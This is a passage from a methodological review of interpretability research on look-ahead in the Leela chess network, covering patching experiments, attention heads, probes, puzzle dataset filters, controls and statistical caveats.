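Another weakness is that the team first noticed this weight by looking at examples, and the paper does not describe testing it on a separate set of puzzles. Among about 1.5 million attention weights, some will look striking by chance. An effect this large across thousands of puzzles is unlikely to be luck, but a new study could look for important heads in half of its puzzles and measure their effects in the other half.

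### Heads that follow the moves of one piece

Information that a rook will land on h4 is useful only if the network can compute what the rook does there. Leela has attention heads that could help. Their weights closely resemble the legal moves of one type of piece, so a "rook head" connects squares along ranks and files. Jenner and colleagues inspected weights in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They left out kings, queens and pawns, for which they found few or unclear examples.

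To test whether these piece-movement heads help Leela look ahead, the researchers blocked information flowing from the 3rd move's target square to every other square through the heads for the moving piece. For a rook move, they zeroed 63 attention weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total.

The intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because the intervention was much larger and used different puzzles. The team included only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the 3rd move, so that this move had consequences left to analyse. The running example illustrates the idea but would not qualify, because it ends in checkmate on the 3rd move. The experiment needed a source that records long lines, and Lichess puzzles often have five or more moves.

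Two controls had little effect. One blocked the same square in heads for other types of piece, which should have done similar harm if all kinds of information simply passed through the 3rd move's target square. The other blocked a random square to test whether the network is just sensitive to damage in these heads.

The controls don't show that the heads exist for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues think the heads probably also serve many simpler functions. A rook head could, for example, keep track of which squares a rook attacks now. In some puzzles the moving piece already attacks important squares, and the same heads would carry that information. A stricter control could block a different square that the same piece can reach in one move but does not use in the solution, such as another square on the rook's rank or file in the running example.

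### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

The first three experiments show that Leela depends on certain squares and connections, but not what information they hold. The probe tests whether the activations contain the third move. After layer 12, it predicted that move's target square with 92% accuracy (plus or minus about one percentage point). The same probe reached only 15% (plus or minus two points) on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

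Guessing among the 64 squares at random would give 1.6%. The random network probably does better because its activations still contain the board in scrambled form, and a trained probe can pick up some regularities from it. The comparison therefore measures how much the probe can work out with little help from the network, and rules out that the probe computes the answer entirely by itself.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest, about 6,750. They repeated the training five times and found that the training settings made almost no difference to accuracy. A second probe used the 3rd move's target square to predict which square the piece came from.

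Such high accuracy is possible only because the lines are forced and Leela solves the puzzles. The probe may still rely partly on threats or promising moves on the current board, which a random network has not learned to represent. A stricter comparison would use a trained but weak network such as LD2, which gives both of the player's moves a low probability. If the same probe could read the 3rd move from LD2, the 92% would be much weaker evidence of look-ahead. A low score would be harder to interpret than a high one, because LD2 also keeps fewer numbers for each square.

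An even simpler control needs no probe. A program could pick the legal move to which Leela gives the second-highest probability in each puzzle's starting position, and check how often it lands on the 3rd move's target square. The probe should clearly beat this guess.

### Do the results depend on the measure or the network?

A move's log odds can fall simply because a competing move has gained. Jenner and colleagues therefore repeated the interventions with the value head, using the log odds of winning. The results were similar overall, and L12H12 was about as important as before. The only new finding was that another attention head, L14H3, seemed very important for the value head. These results make it unlikely that the main effects come only from competition between moves, although they are not an independent replication, since the policy and value heads share almost the whole network.

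Another possible concern is that the experiments used a version of Leela that the team had fine-tuned to ignore the game's history, which could have changed how the network works. Sandmann and colleagues ran the main analyses on the original network instead. They downloaded the game behind each puzzle and replayed it to give the network the seven earlier positions.

An altered position has no real history, so they gave it the history of the original puzzle. As a result, no legal move leads from the last position in that history to the altered one. To check whether this mismatch mattered, they repeated the patching with copies of the current position in place of the history, and again with the fine-tuned network. All three versions gave the same qualitative results. On the puzzles the original network solves, the probe reached 90%, close to the earlier 92%.

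### The missing effect of the opponent's reply

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the squares of the 2nd move, Black's reply, though the reply should matter if Leela works through a line one move at a time. In most of their puzzles the first two moves share a target square, which could hide an effect of the reply. But the reply's square did not stand out even in the puzzles where the two squares differ. Cutting the connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 2nd move's also had even less effect than cutting the one to the 1st move's.

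They offer two explanations and do not know which is right. The first is that the reply is usually obvious in this dataset, which is likely because the filter requires LD2 to give it a high probability. The second is that losing information about the reply would not lead the network to reject the first move. The recorded reply is Black's best, so if the network evaluated a different reply instead, the first move would look at least as good for White.

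The network can have information about the reply even when patching gives a null result. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz trained probes on lines in which five moves land on five different squares. The probes predicted the target squares of both the 2nd and the 4th move with high accuracy, usually best at layer 13. They were less accurate on the 4th move than on the 5th, even though the 4th comes earlier, so Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly than the player's. However, the probe on a random network also did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones, so part of the reply can be predicted from the board alone.

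A new dataset of puzzles where Black's only good reply is hard to find could distinguish between the two explanations. If the reply has no effect because it is obvious, an effect should appear in these puzzles. If the second explanation is right, there should still be no effect.

The second explanation also suggests that the reply should matter in positions where a tempting first move fails to a single strong answer. In the earlier example, White's queen move to b7 fails because Black can play the queen to a4. If patching removes information about a4, the move to b7 should gain probability and the correct pawn move to h3 should lose some. The altered position would have to take away Black's strong answer, which the current procedure would rarely do because it searches for changes that spoil the correct first move.

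### What small error bars leave out

The margins of error on these results are very small. For the average reduction of 1.88, the margin is 0.04, which is twice the standard error. The standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of puzzles and s measures how much the effect varies between them. It describes how much the average would vary between samples drawn in the same way. Jenner and colleagues warn that unknown systematic errors could be much larger than the statistical ones.

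Selection is one possible source of such errors. Suppose that the effect averages 1.88 in the 2.5% of Lichess puzzles that pass the filter and 0.3 in the rest. The second number is invented. The average over all the puzzles would then be

0.025 × 1.88 + 0.975 × 0.3 = 0.34

Four times as many filtered puzzles would halve the margin from 0.04 to 0.02, but the gap between 1.88 and 0.34 would stay the same. More data from the same filter can't show what it left out. The result would be correct for the filtered puzzles, but it shouldn't be applied to chess puzzles in general or to ordinary games.

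Sandmann and colleagues also narrowed the set after the filter. They found a suitable altered position for 20,670 of the 23,601 solved puzzles. They then removed every puzzle in which the squares they wanted to compare overlapped, for example because the edit was on a square where a later move lands. This left 12,080 puzzles, about half of the solved set and 1.3% of the original 900,000. They say they excluded overlapping puzzles following Jenner and colleagues, whose patching averages probably also cover far fewer than 22,500 puzzles.

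The effect also varies widely between puzzles, despite the small standard error. A standard error of 0.02 implies a standard deviation of about 3.0 if the average covers 22,500 puzzles, or about 2.2 if it covers 12,000. Both are larger than the average effect of 1.88, so the set could contain some puzzles with a huge effect and many with almost none.

The formula further assumes that the puzzles are independent. Puzzles with the same mating attack may produce similar effects, so each one adds less information than a completely new puzzle. If puzzles come in groups of m and the effects within a group have correlation r, the effective number of puzzles is

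n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the puzzles came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 22,500 puzzles would count as about 4,100 independent ones. The margin would grow from 0.04 to 0.09, which is still far smaller than 1.88. Chance therefore does not plausibly explain the main result, and a new study would gain more from different kinds of positions than from more puzzles of the same kind.

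### Controls for a new set

The table lists controls that would help a new dataset, and whether Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, or Sandmann and colleagues report them.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Reported in these three papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles that LD2 also solves | The 3rd move's square matters in any puzzle | No |
| Quiet positions matched for material | It matters in any position | No |
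| Other filter thresholds | The result depends on one cutoff | Not separately from other changes |
| A second weak network | The result reflects LD2's blind spots | No |
| Splits that keep each game together | The probe benefits from related positions | No |
| The original network with game history | Fine-tuning created the effects | Yes, by Sandmann and colleagues |
| The strongest other attention weight | Any strong connection would matter as much | Yes, on failed puzzles |

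The first control should be a set of easy puzzles, to test whether the filter isolates what it is meant to. A researcher could keep the conditions on Leela and on the opponent's reply, but require LD2 to give each of the player's moves at least 50% probability. If Leela relies less on look-ahead when simple cues are enough, patching the 3rd move's target square should have a smaller effect in these puzzles. An equally large effect would mean that the filter had failed, either because Leela looks ahead even in easy puzzles or because the square matters for some other reason.

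The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise similar. The easy puzzles should match the hard ones in length, in the probability that Leela gives the correct move, and in the proportion of lines whose first two moves share a target square, which is much higher in the hard puzzles. The usual rule for altered positions rejects any change that noticeably affects LD2's output. In a puzzle that LD2 solves, a change that spoils the solution will often also lower the probability LD2 gives the original move, so few candidates would pass. The researcher could instead drop this rule for both groups and use an engine to confirm that the original move fails.

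Quiet positions test whether the target square of any later move is important, even when there is no tactic. They should contain the same pieces as the puzzles, since moving or removing one piece may matter more on an emptier board. They also need a recorded line with one clearly best move at each step. Few ordinary positions have such a line, but the Lichess collection of engine evaluations is large enough to search for them. Sandmann and colleagues used 10,000 positions from engine games for a different purpose, to follow how Leela's move preferences change from layer to layer.

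The existing studies do not show how much the filter's thresholds matter. Sandmann and colleagues used thresholds of 5% and 70%, probably the same as in the original code, and Cruz loosened them only for seven-move puzzles, so the length of the line changed too. A proper test would change only LD2's threshold and repeat the patching at, say, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

The rules for altered positions have been tested slightly better. Jenner and colleagues required only that the change not make the position much better for the player. Sandmann and colleagues required it to make the position worse, with the player's probability of winning minus that of losing falling by more than 0.1. The third move's target square stood out under both rules.

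All three papers use LD2 both to select puzzles and to choose the changes. To replace it properly, a researcher would have to use the second weak network for both steps, then compare the results on puzzles that only one network selects. Puzzles that both networks select can't show how the networks differ in the positions they miss.

The final control is to keep puzzles from the same game together when splitting the data to train and test the probe. One game can contain several blunders and so produce several puzzles, often with the same king position and pawn structure. In a random 70/30 split, two puzzles from the same game end up on opposite sides 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The probe could then get some test puzzles right because it was trained on a related board. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues mention keeping games together in their 70/30 splits.

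Such pairs are probably too rare to explain much of the gap between 92% and 15%, but they are easy to keep on the same side of the split because every Lichess record links to its game. A stricter split would also keep together puzzles with nearly identical boards or the same mating pattern. If accuracy fell sharply on patterns missing from the training puzzles, the probe would have been relying more on familiar attacks than on a general code for the 3rd move.

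## Split the set by squares, length and checkmate

An average over 22,500 puzzles describes Leela well only if the network handles most of them similarly. Jenner and colleagues had reason to doubt this, because 83% of their puzzles begin with two moves to the same square, a pattern the filter favors. They therefore repeated their experiments separately on puzzles where the first two moves share a target square and puzzles where they don't.

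### A reversal in the smaller group

Most effects had the same shape in both groups but were much weaker in the roughly 3,800 puzzles where the first two squares differ. The scales of Jenner and colleagues' charts suggest that patching the most influential attention head lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 0.4 on average when the squares were the same, and by less than 0.2 when they differed.

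Over the whole set, cutting L12H12's one connection from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's does more damage than cutting all the head's other connections together. In the group with different squares, the reverse is true. Both comparisons set 4,095 connections against one, so that imbalance alone can't explain the change. Cutting the other connections also does more damage in this group than over the whole set, while the other ablations do less. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different, though apparently less important, function in these puzzles.

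The figures for the whole set did not show this. Cutting the single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of all puzzles, or at least 2,250. Even if all 2,250 had a shared square, they would make up only 12% of the puzzles with one.

### Naming a line by its squares

Two groups are still too coarse, because when the first two target squares differ, the 3rd move may either capture the piece that just moved or go to another square. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* introduces a digit code that separates these cases. The target square of the 1st move gets the digit 1. Each later move repeats its target square's digit if that square has already been a target in the line, and otherwise gets the next unused digit.

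| Line | Target squares in order | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The knight sacrifice from the running example | g6, g6, h4 | 112 |
| The sample Lichess record 00sHx | e6, d8, f8 | 123 |
| An invented attack with two sacrifices | h7, h7, g5, g5, h5 | 11223 |

In the invented line, White's bishop takes a pawn on h7 and Black's king takes the bishop. White's knight goes to g5, where another black piece takes it, and White's queen then gives check on h5. The prefix M marks a line that ends in checkmate and N marks one that does not, so the full codes are M112, M123 and N11223.

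There are 5 possible codes for a line of three moves, 52 for five moves and 877 for seven. The rules of chess exclude some of these and allow the code 121 only when the opponent captures en passant. Otherwise, the player's own piece would still be on the square that the player needs to move to. An en passant capture empties that square because it takes a pawn without landing where the pawn stood.

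The code ignores the starting square of each move. To check that this loses little, Cruz divided the 112 puzzles by which starting squares coincided with other squares in the line. The patching results were much the same in the three groups shown, and patching a starting square had a negligible effect.

### What the patterns separate in three-move lines

Four of the five three-move patterns occur often enough to study, and Leela's responses to them differ.

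| Pattern | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the 3rd move's square | Attention heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent moves to the player's new square, normally capturing, and the player continues elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves go to different squares | Intermediate | None |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that has just replied | Weakest | None |
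| 111 | All three moves go to one square | Impossible to separate from the 1st move's | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by an average of 0.73 in the 112 puzzles. The average over the whole set was between 0.4 and 0.5, judging from the chart by Jenner and colleagues. The head therefore matters more than average in the 112 puzzles and much less in the others. Jenner and colleagues saw the reversal in the group of puzzles that begin 122 or 123, which fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 matters little there.

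The weak effect in 122 may come partly from the dataset. According to Cruz, the weak network LD2 has to miss only the 1st move, so a 122 puzzle can enter the set even if its 3rd move is an obvious capture. Leela may then need to represent only that one of its pieces controls the square where the opponent's piece will land, and could store that information on the controlling piece's square. Selecting 122 puzzles in which LD2 also misses the capture would help distinguish this explanation from a real difference in how Leela processes such lines.

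### The same order at later moves

Cruz proposes that the three-move result is one case of a more general rule about any move by the player, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The squares of these three moves form the pattern ACC, ABC or AAC, where different letters stand for different squares and C is always the square of the last move. Under the proposed rule, patching C has the smallest effect in ACC and the largest in AAC, wherever the three moves occur in the line.

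| Move whose square is C | ACC | ABC | AAC | Do the effects rise from left to right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 122 | 123 | 112 | Yes |
| 5th | 11122 | 11123 | 11112 | Yes |
| 5th | 11233 | 11234 | 11223 | Yes |
| 5th | 12344 | 12345 | 12334 | Yes |
| 7th | 1123344 | 1123345 | 1123334 | Partly: the last two are about equal |
| 7th | 1123455 | 1123456 | 1123445 | Partly: the last two are about equal |

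Cruz formed the hypothesis from these same results, so they are not an independent test of it. But three items can be ordered in six ways, so if the order in each row were random, all four rows for the 3rd and 5th moves would agree only once in 6³ = 216 cases. The shared order is therefore probably not due to chance, although it could reflect how the filter and the altered positions treat each pattern as well as how Leela works.

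The rule is less reliable for the 3rd move in longer lines. The 3rd move's square had about the same effect in 12223, 12334 and 11223. If only the first three moves mattered, the effect should be smallest in 12223, larger in 12334 and largest in 11223.

L12H12 follows the same rule in many lines. It carries information from the 5th move's square to the 1st move's in 11223 and 11112. It carries less in 11234 and none in 11222 or 12344. When a line contains AAC twice, the later occurrence often takes precedence. In 11223, for example, the first three moves and the last three both form AAC, and the head mainly carries information from the 5th move's square.

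Two patterns contradict this account of the head. In 12334, the last three moves form AAC, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the 5th move's square to an earlier one. Instead, it carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st. In 12344, the first three moves form ABC and should produce a moderate connection from the 3rd move's square to the 1st, but Cruz found none. Seven-move lines that begin 123 also lack this connection.

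Patching the 5th move's square in 12334 has the predicted large effect, even though L12H12 does not behave as predicted. The information must therefore reach the output by another route. The head's behavior is stronger evidence against a single rule for L12H12 than against Leela using the 5th move. An experimenter who looked only at that head might have concluded that Leela ignores the 5th move in these lines.

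### Mating and non-mating lines

Cruz also divided the patterns by whether the line ends in checkmate. L12H12's connection from the 3rd move's square to the 1st was much more important in M112 than in N112. In five-move lines, another head in the same layer, L12H17, tended to matter more when there was no mate.

An average could easily hide such specialization. Suppose one head lowers the log odds by 0.8 in mating lines and 0.1 in others, and a second head does the reverse. In a set with equal numbers of each kind of line, both heads would average 0.45 and look like equally important parts of one mechanism.

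Patching L12H17 does little in three-move puzzles, so a set limited to them would miss its effect. In five-move lines, the head matters most when the first two squares are the same and the last two differ, especially if the last move returns to the first square, as in 11231. There, Leela relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. Cruz's description of the head is not fully consistent, because the paper also lists 11222 and 12223 among the patterns where it has a strong effect, and neither fits the description. A third head, L13H3, seems to carry the same kind of information in some other lines that begin with a shared square, but its role is smaller.

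Some patterns have no clear head to study. In 12233 and 12234, patching individual heads had no strong effect. In 11111 and 11112, patching L11H10 and L11H13 affected the network, but cutting those heads' connections between the squares of the line did little. These heads may carry information between other squares, which a search based only on target squares would miss.

### How far the evidence reaches

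Cruz used the longer puzzles in the set from Jenner and colleagues for the 5th move. For the 7th, Cruz used the separate set of about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, in which the 7th move lands on a square that none of the player's earlier moves used. Cruz analyzed only patterns with at least 50 puzzles, so the seven-move set could supply at most about 44 of the 877 conceivable patterns.

The evidence that Leela looks ahead to the 5th move is fairly good. Patching that move's square has a noticeable effect in most five-move patterns and a strong one in 11223. Patching the 7th move's square has only a small effect in most patterns. In 1123456, a probe could predict that square only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. L12H12 has a small connection from the 7th move's square to the 1st move's square in three patterns, but in 1112345 and 1234567 it seems to connect squares outside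 the recorded line. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of how far Leela can look ahead.

That conclusion is plausible, but the dataset makes it hard to tell whether the limit lies in Leela or in the measurement. The seven-move set was not filtered by how predictable the opponent's replies are. Suppose each recorded reply matches the one Leela predicts 80% of the time. The recorded 3rd move then depends on one matching reply, and the 7th depends on three. All three match in only 0.8³ = 51% of puzzles, so probe accuracy would fall with distance even if Leela calculated every line perfectly.

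The probe may also have too few examples. The version that Jenner and colleagues used has two 32 × 768 matrices, or about 49,000 parameters to learn. Even 70% of the entire seven-move set is only about 1,540 puzzles, and a single pattern has fewer. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

Small groups make the patching results uncertain too. Jenner and colleagues' results imply a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 to 3.0 between puzzles, so the margin of error for a group of 50 would be between 0.6 and 0.8. That could be larger than the effect of the 7th move, though the margin would be smaller if the effects of later moves vary less.

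Longer puzzles are also scarcer and harder for networks to solve. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tested the newer network BT4 on Lichess checkmates. It solved 97.0% of mates in two (three moves in the count used here), 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. The researchers used 20,000 puzzles for each shorter length but could find only 5,000 mates in five. Keeping only the puzzles that the network solves therefore shrinks the groups that were already smallest.

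### Two lines in one position

To find out whether Leela considers more than one continuation, Cruz built a set in which the network hesitates between two first moves. In line A, the moves are 1A, 2A and 3A, and in line B they are 1B, 2B and 3B. A puzzle had to meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The recorded line has exactly three moves | No later squares to account for |
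| The recorded line does not end in checkmate | Leela seems to treat mating lines differently |
| Leela gives each of the two first moves at least 30% | The network is undecided |
| After each first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70% | Each line has a predictable reply |
| After each reply, Leela gives one 3rd move at least 70% | Each line has a known follow-up |
| One of the two lines is the recorded solution | Leela is at least close to solving the puzzle |
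| The squares of 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B all differ | Patching can separate the four moves |
| The squares of the 2nd moves differ from those of the 3rd moves | The reply cannot account for an effect of the 3rd move |
| LD2 gives the first move less than 5% and the reply more than 70% | The same difficulty and forcing limits as in Cruz's account of the original set |
| One altered position spoils both lines | The change does not favor either line |

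Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 passed, or about one in 6,700. The results cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, 267 in all. Two groups are below the 50-puzzle minimum that Cruz used elsewhere. The network was also meant to be more evenly divided between the first moves. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, it noticeably favors one of them, which Cruz thinks may explain some of the weaker effects.

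Lichess requires each puzzle to have a single good move, so one of the two lines in this set starts with a mistake. The two first moves are about equal in Leela's probabilities, but not in quality, as Cruz describes them. The set therefore tests a correct line against a tempting wrong one. The same requirement explains why Cruz found no puzzle in which two first moves both lead to mate in two, so the absence of such puzzles doesn't show whether Leela's training included such positions.

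Patching the square of 1B consistently made Leela more likely to choose 1A, and patching the square of 1A made it more likely to choose 1B. This was nearly certain, because a first move's square directly affects that move's score, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. More interestingly, patching the square of 3B often raised the odds of 1A, and patching the square of 3A often raised those of 1B. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and clearest in the patterns that L12H12 responds to strongly.

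### Does Leela compare the lines?

If Leela had worked out only one line, information about the other line's 3rd move should have made little difference. The results therefore support the view that later moves in both lines affect its choice. They also count in favor of the view that Leela compares the lines, if comparison only requires each line's later moves to affect the score of its own first move. But Cruz reports the log odds of the two first moves, which don't show which move's score changed.

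In an invented example, Leela gives 1A and 1B 45% each and all other moves 10% together. Patching 3B then lowers the logit of 1B by 1 and changes nothing else. After the softmax, 1A has 63%, 1B has 23% and the others together have 14%. The log odds of 1A have risen by 0.73, although its logit is unchanged.

The ratio of each first move to the other moves shows the difference. In the example, it stays at 4.5 for 1A and falls to 1.7 for 1B. If patching 3B also changed the ratio for 1A, that would be evidence that the network compares the lines more closely, with its assessment of one depending on what it computed about the other. Anyone with Cruz's set could calculate these ratios from the same patching runs.

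Existing evidence suggests that Leela mostly handles the lines separately. In the two-line puzzles, L12H12 carried information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, with little connection between the lines. Cruz found connections between lines in a few handmade positions with two mates in two, but these positions are unusual.

Jenner's informal test of positions with two mates suggests some combination of lines in the value head's evaluation, but it covered only a few puzzles. Filan asked whether a Lichess tag might identify more such puzzles. Jenner doubted it, because the tags mostly describe motifs as people think of them.

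*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also suggests separate processing in BT4. The paper breaks the network's computation into features, components that often have a recognizable meaning, such as the presence of an enemy knight on a square. For each of BT4's two preferred moves, the researchers found the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. They then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

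| Positions | Average overlap | Roughly how many of the 100 features the moves share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| BT4 clearly prefers one move | 1.63% | 3 |
| BT4 is undecided | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |

Random lists would overlap by 0.17%. In positions where BT4 clearly prefers one move, switching off a feature changed later features on the same move's list by an average of 67.1%, but those on the other move's list by only 1.8%. The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning. It fits a network that scores each move mostly on its own and then chooses between them with a softmax. However, the features on these lists may concern the present board as well as future moves, so the result shows that BT4 processes candidate moves separately, not that it processes whole lines separately.

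### Decide the splits before filtering

It is better to choose the groups before filtering, decide how many puzzles each one needs, and then work out how large the source must be. A researcher who filters first has to accept whatever groups remain.

The number per group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If two groups each contain m puzzles and the effects have a standard deviation s, the margin of error on the difference between their averages is

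2s × √(2/m)

With s = 2.2 and m = 400, the margin is 0.31. With groups of 50 it would be 0.88, enough to hide most of the differences between patterns. To find the number of source puzzles, divide m by the share of the source that ends up in the group. The yields of the existing sets give a rough idea of what 400 puzzles would take:

| Group | Yield so far | Source puzzles needed for 400 |
|---|---|---|
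| First two squares the same | 18,700 of 900,000 | 19,000 |
| First two squares different | 3,800 of 900,000 | 95,000 |
| Seven moves, all patterns together | 2,200 of 4,062,423 | 740,000 |
| Two lines, all patterns together | 609 of 4,062,423 | 2.7 million |
| One seven-move pattern, if it makes up 5% of that set | 110 of 4,062,423 | 15 million |
| The smallest two-line group | 36 of 4,062,423 | 45 million |

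Lichess had about 6.4 million puzzles in September 2026, so it could supply the first four groups but not the last two. Splitting each group into mating and non-mating lines would at least double the number of puzzles needed, and more than double it if one kind is rare.

When there are too few puzzles to fill a group, a researcher can merge patterns by their last three moves. Among five-move and seven-move codes in which the player's squares all differ, this leaves three groups: ACC, ABC and AAC. These would be large enough to test Cruz's rule on new puzzles, but the researcher should also report patterns such as 12334 separately where there are enough puzzles, because merging would hide the exceptions. Loosening the filter for rare patterns is riskier. If the filter is looser for seven-move puzzles than for five-move puzzles, as it was in Cruz's study, a weaker effect could come from either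 the length or the filter.

Choosing the groups in advance also limits false discoveries. A study of 20 patterns and 360 attention heads produces 7,200 averages. If 1% of them crossed the threshold for a notable effect by chance, 72 heads would seem to specialize in some pattern. Cruz guarded against selective reporting by analyzing every pattern with enough examples. Finding heads in one half of each group and measuring them in the other would reduce the risk further, but each group would need twice as many source puzzles.

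## Include the puzzles the network gets wrong

These results come almost entirely from puzzles that Leela solves, because an experimenter can't tell which line to look for in a puzzle it fails. Jenner and colleagues also wrote that there was no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in those puzzles.

A network can work out the correct line and still play something else, and a dataset of only solved puzzles would miss these cases. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles where T82 seems to do this. They call them forgotten puzzles because the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

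### Reading a move from every layer

To find these puzzles, they used a method called the logit lens, which applies the network's own policy head to an intermediate layer. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each step updates the numbers h on a square in the same way:

new h = normalize(2.34 × h + output of the step)

Here "normalize" means to bring the numbers to a standard spread and then multiply them by learned factors. To read the network's move after a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the output of every later step to zero but kept the normalization, so that the policy head received numbers in roughly the form it normally receives. They also removed the constants that the later steps add. Keeping the normalization constants changes no layer's solve rate by more than 2.7 percentage points, and nearly the same puzzles count as forgotten.

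Training a small decoder for each layer instead, as some researchers do, would be a poor choice here. Each decoder is trained to match the network's final output, so it would tend to hide the disagreements that define a forgotten puzzle.

In some puzzles, the network favors the winning move at an earlier layer but ranks another move first in its final output. In one, the winning move is a queen capture on f1 that gives check. Its probability is 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 (the second to last, counting from 0) and 6% in the final output, where a queen retreat to c8 ranks first with 37%. In another, the winning move is a rook sacrifice that captures on g7 with check to win the queen. Its probability reaches 83% at layer 10 but falls to 32% in the final output, behind a quiet king move with 53%.

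A correct move at an intermediate layer may also be a coincidence. The policy head was trained on only the last layer, and early readouts seem to favour captures. In one puzzle that the network solves, six wrong captures share about 90% of the probability at layer 0. A puzzle whose solution starts with a capture could therefore count as forgotten even if the network never calculated why the capture wins. The rook capture on g7 already ranks first at layer 0, but its later rise to 83% suggests that it reflects more than an early preference for captures.

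The same readout also shows forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and in the version of T82 that ignores the game's history.

### Two sets that differ in the outcome

Sandmann and colleagues applied the same difficulty filter to their forgotten puzzles as to their solved ones. A forgotten puzzle also had to meet two further conditions:

- The correct 1st move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.
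- Once the earlier moves are on the board, the full network gives each of the player's later moves more than 50%.

The second condition makes lucky hits less likely because the network must also continue the line correctly, but this doesn't show that the network found the continuation in advance. The condition also removes every puzzle in which the network would miss the follow-up, and those are the failures where look-ahead is most likely to have broken down.

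| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Puzzles with a suitable altered position | 7,460 | 20,670 |
| Puzzles used for patching | 5,597 | 12,080 |
| Correct move at layer 13, median probability | 26% | 47% |
| Correct move in the final output, median probability | 16% | 80% |

Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the two sets combined, so a solved-only set leaves out a large group.

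The correct move still ranks first at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles (44%). A researcher who wants to study what the last layer does should use only these puzzles, because in the rest the correct move has already dropped from first place by then.

The rule for altered positions also had to change. For solved puzzles, the edit must push the correct move's probability below 10%. The queen capture on f1 is already below 10% before any edit, so even a useless edit would pass. For forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.0. A move at 16%, for example, would have to drop to about 6.5% or lower.

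This requirement is weaker than the one for solved puzzles, where a move at 80% has to lose about 3.6 in log odds to fall below 10%. Patching can therefore have smaller effects in forgotten puzzles simply because the edits are milder. The comparison should be about which squares have the largest effects, not how large those effects are.

### The look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three original tests, which patch squares, cut attention connections and train probes. Patching gave a similar pattern in both sets. The future squares had the largest effect in earlier layers, and the 1st move's target square had the largest effect in the late layers. In lines of five or more moves, they took the largest effect among the target squares of the 3rd and later moves, so the result doesn't isolate the 3rd move as cleanly as the original test did.

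In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles, patching the 3rd move's square had an effect above the 95th percentile of the effects of patching random squares, which is a sign of look-ahead. A square with no special role would exceed that level about 5% of the time.

Cutting L12H12's connection from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of forgotten puzzles, as in the original study. In 61.6% of them, this connection had a larger effect than the other 4,095 combined. In the queen-capture example, cutting it lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so information from the future square was supporting the move even though the network would not have chosen it.

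A harder test is whether the connection helps rank the correct move first at layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues selected the 2,068 puzzles where the correct move ranks first at that layer and patching shows a sign of look-ahead.

| Connections cut | Correct move loses first place at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| L12H12, from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% |
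| The strongest other one in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The same 3rd-to-1st connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other one in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The control cuts have some effect because the correct move often has only a narrow lead at this layer. The true share of puzzles that depend on information from the future square could be higher than 44.4%, because that information may also travel through other heads.

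Probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. This gap may come entirely from the data rather than the network. Training on 70% of each set gives about 6,050 forgotten puzzles but 16,500 solved ones, so the probe for forgotten puzzles has far fewer examples to learn from. Probes on a random network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, which suggests that the 3rd moves in these puzzles are harder to predict from the board alone. A better comparison would train a probe on solved puzzles and test it on forgotten ones. High accuracy would show that the network represents the future move in the same way whether or not it chooses the right first move.

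The results for the value head are less clear. The value head assigns an average win probability of 21.6% to forgotten puzzles and 63.0% to solved ones. When it evaluates the board after the correct move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%.

Sandmann and colleagues argue that a network can work out a win and still rate its position as unlikely to win, because the value head learns to predict the result of the network's own play, including its mistakes. To check this, they averaged the value head's predictions after every legal move, weighted by the probability of each move. This gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. The low value is therefore consistent with a policy that usually misses the win. Even so, the winning line mainly shows up as support for one move, and neither output indicates that the position is won.

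### A late preference for safe play

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead, which may help explain why it gets them wrong.

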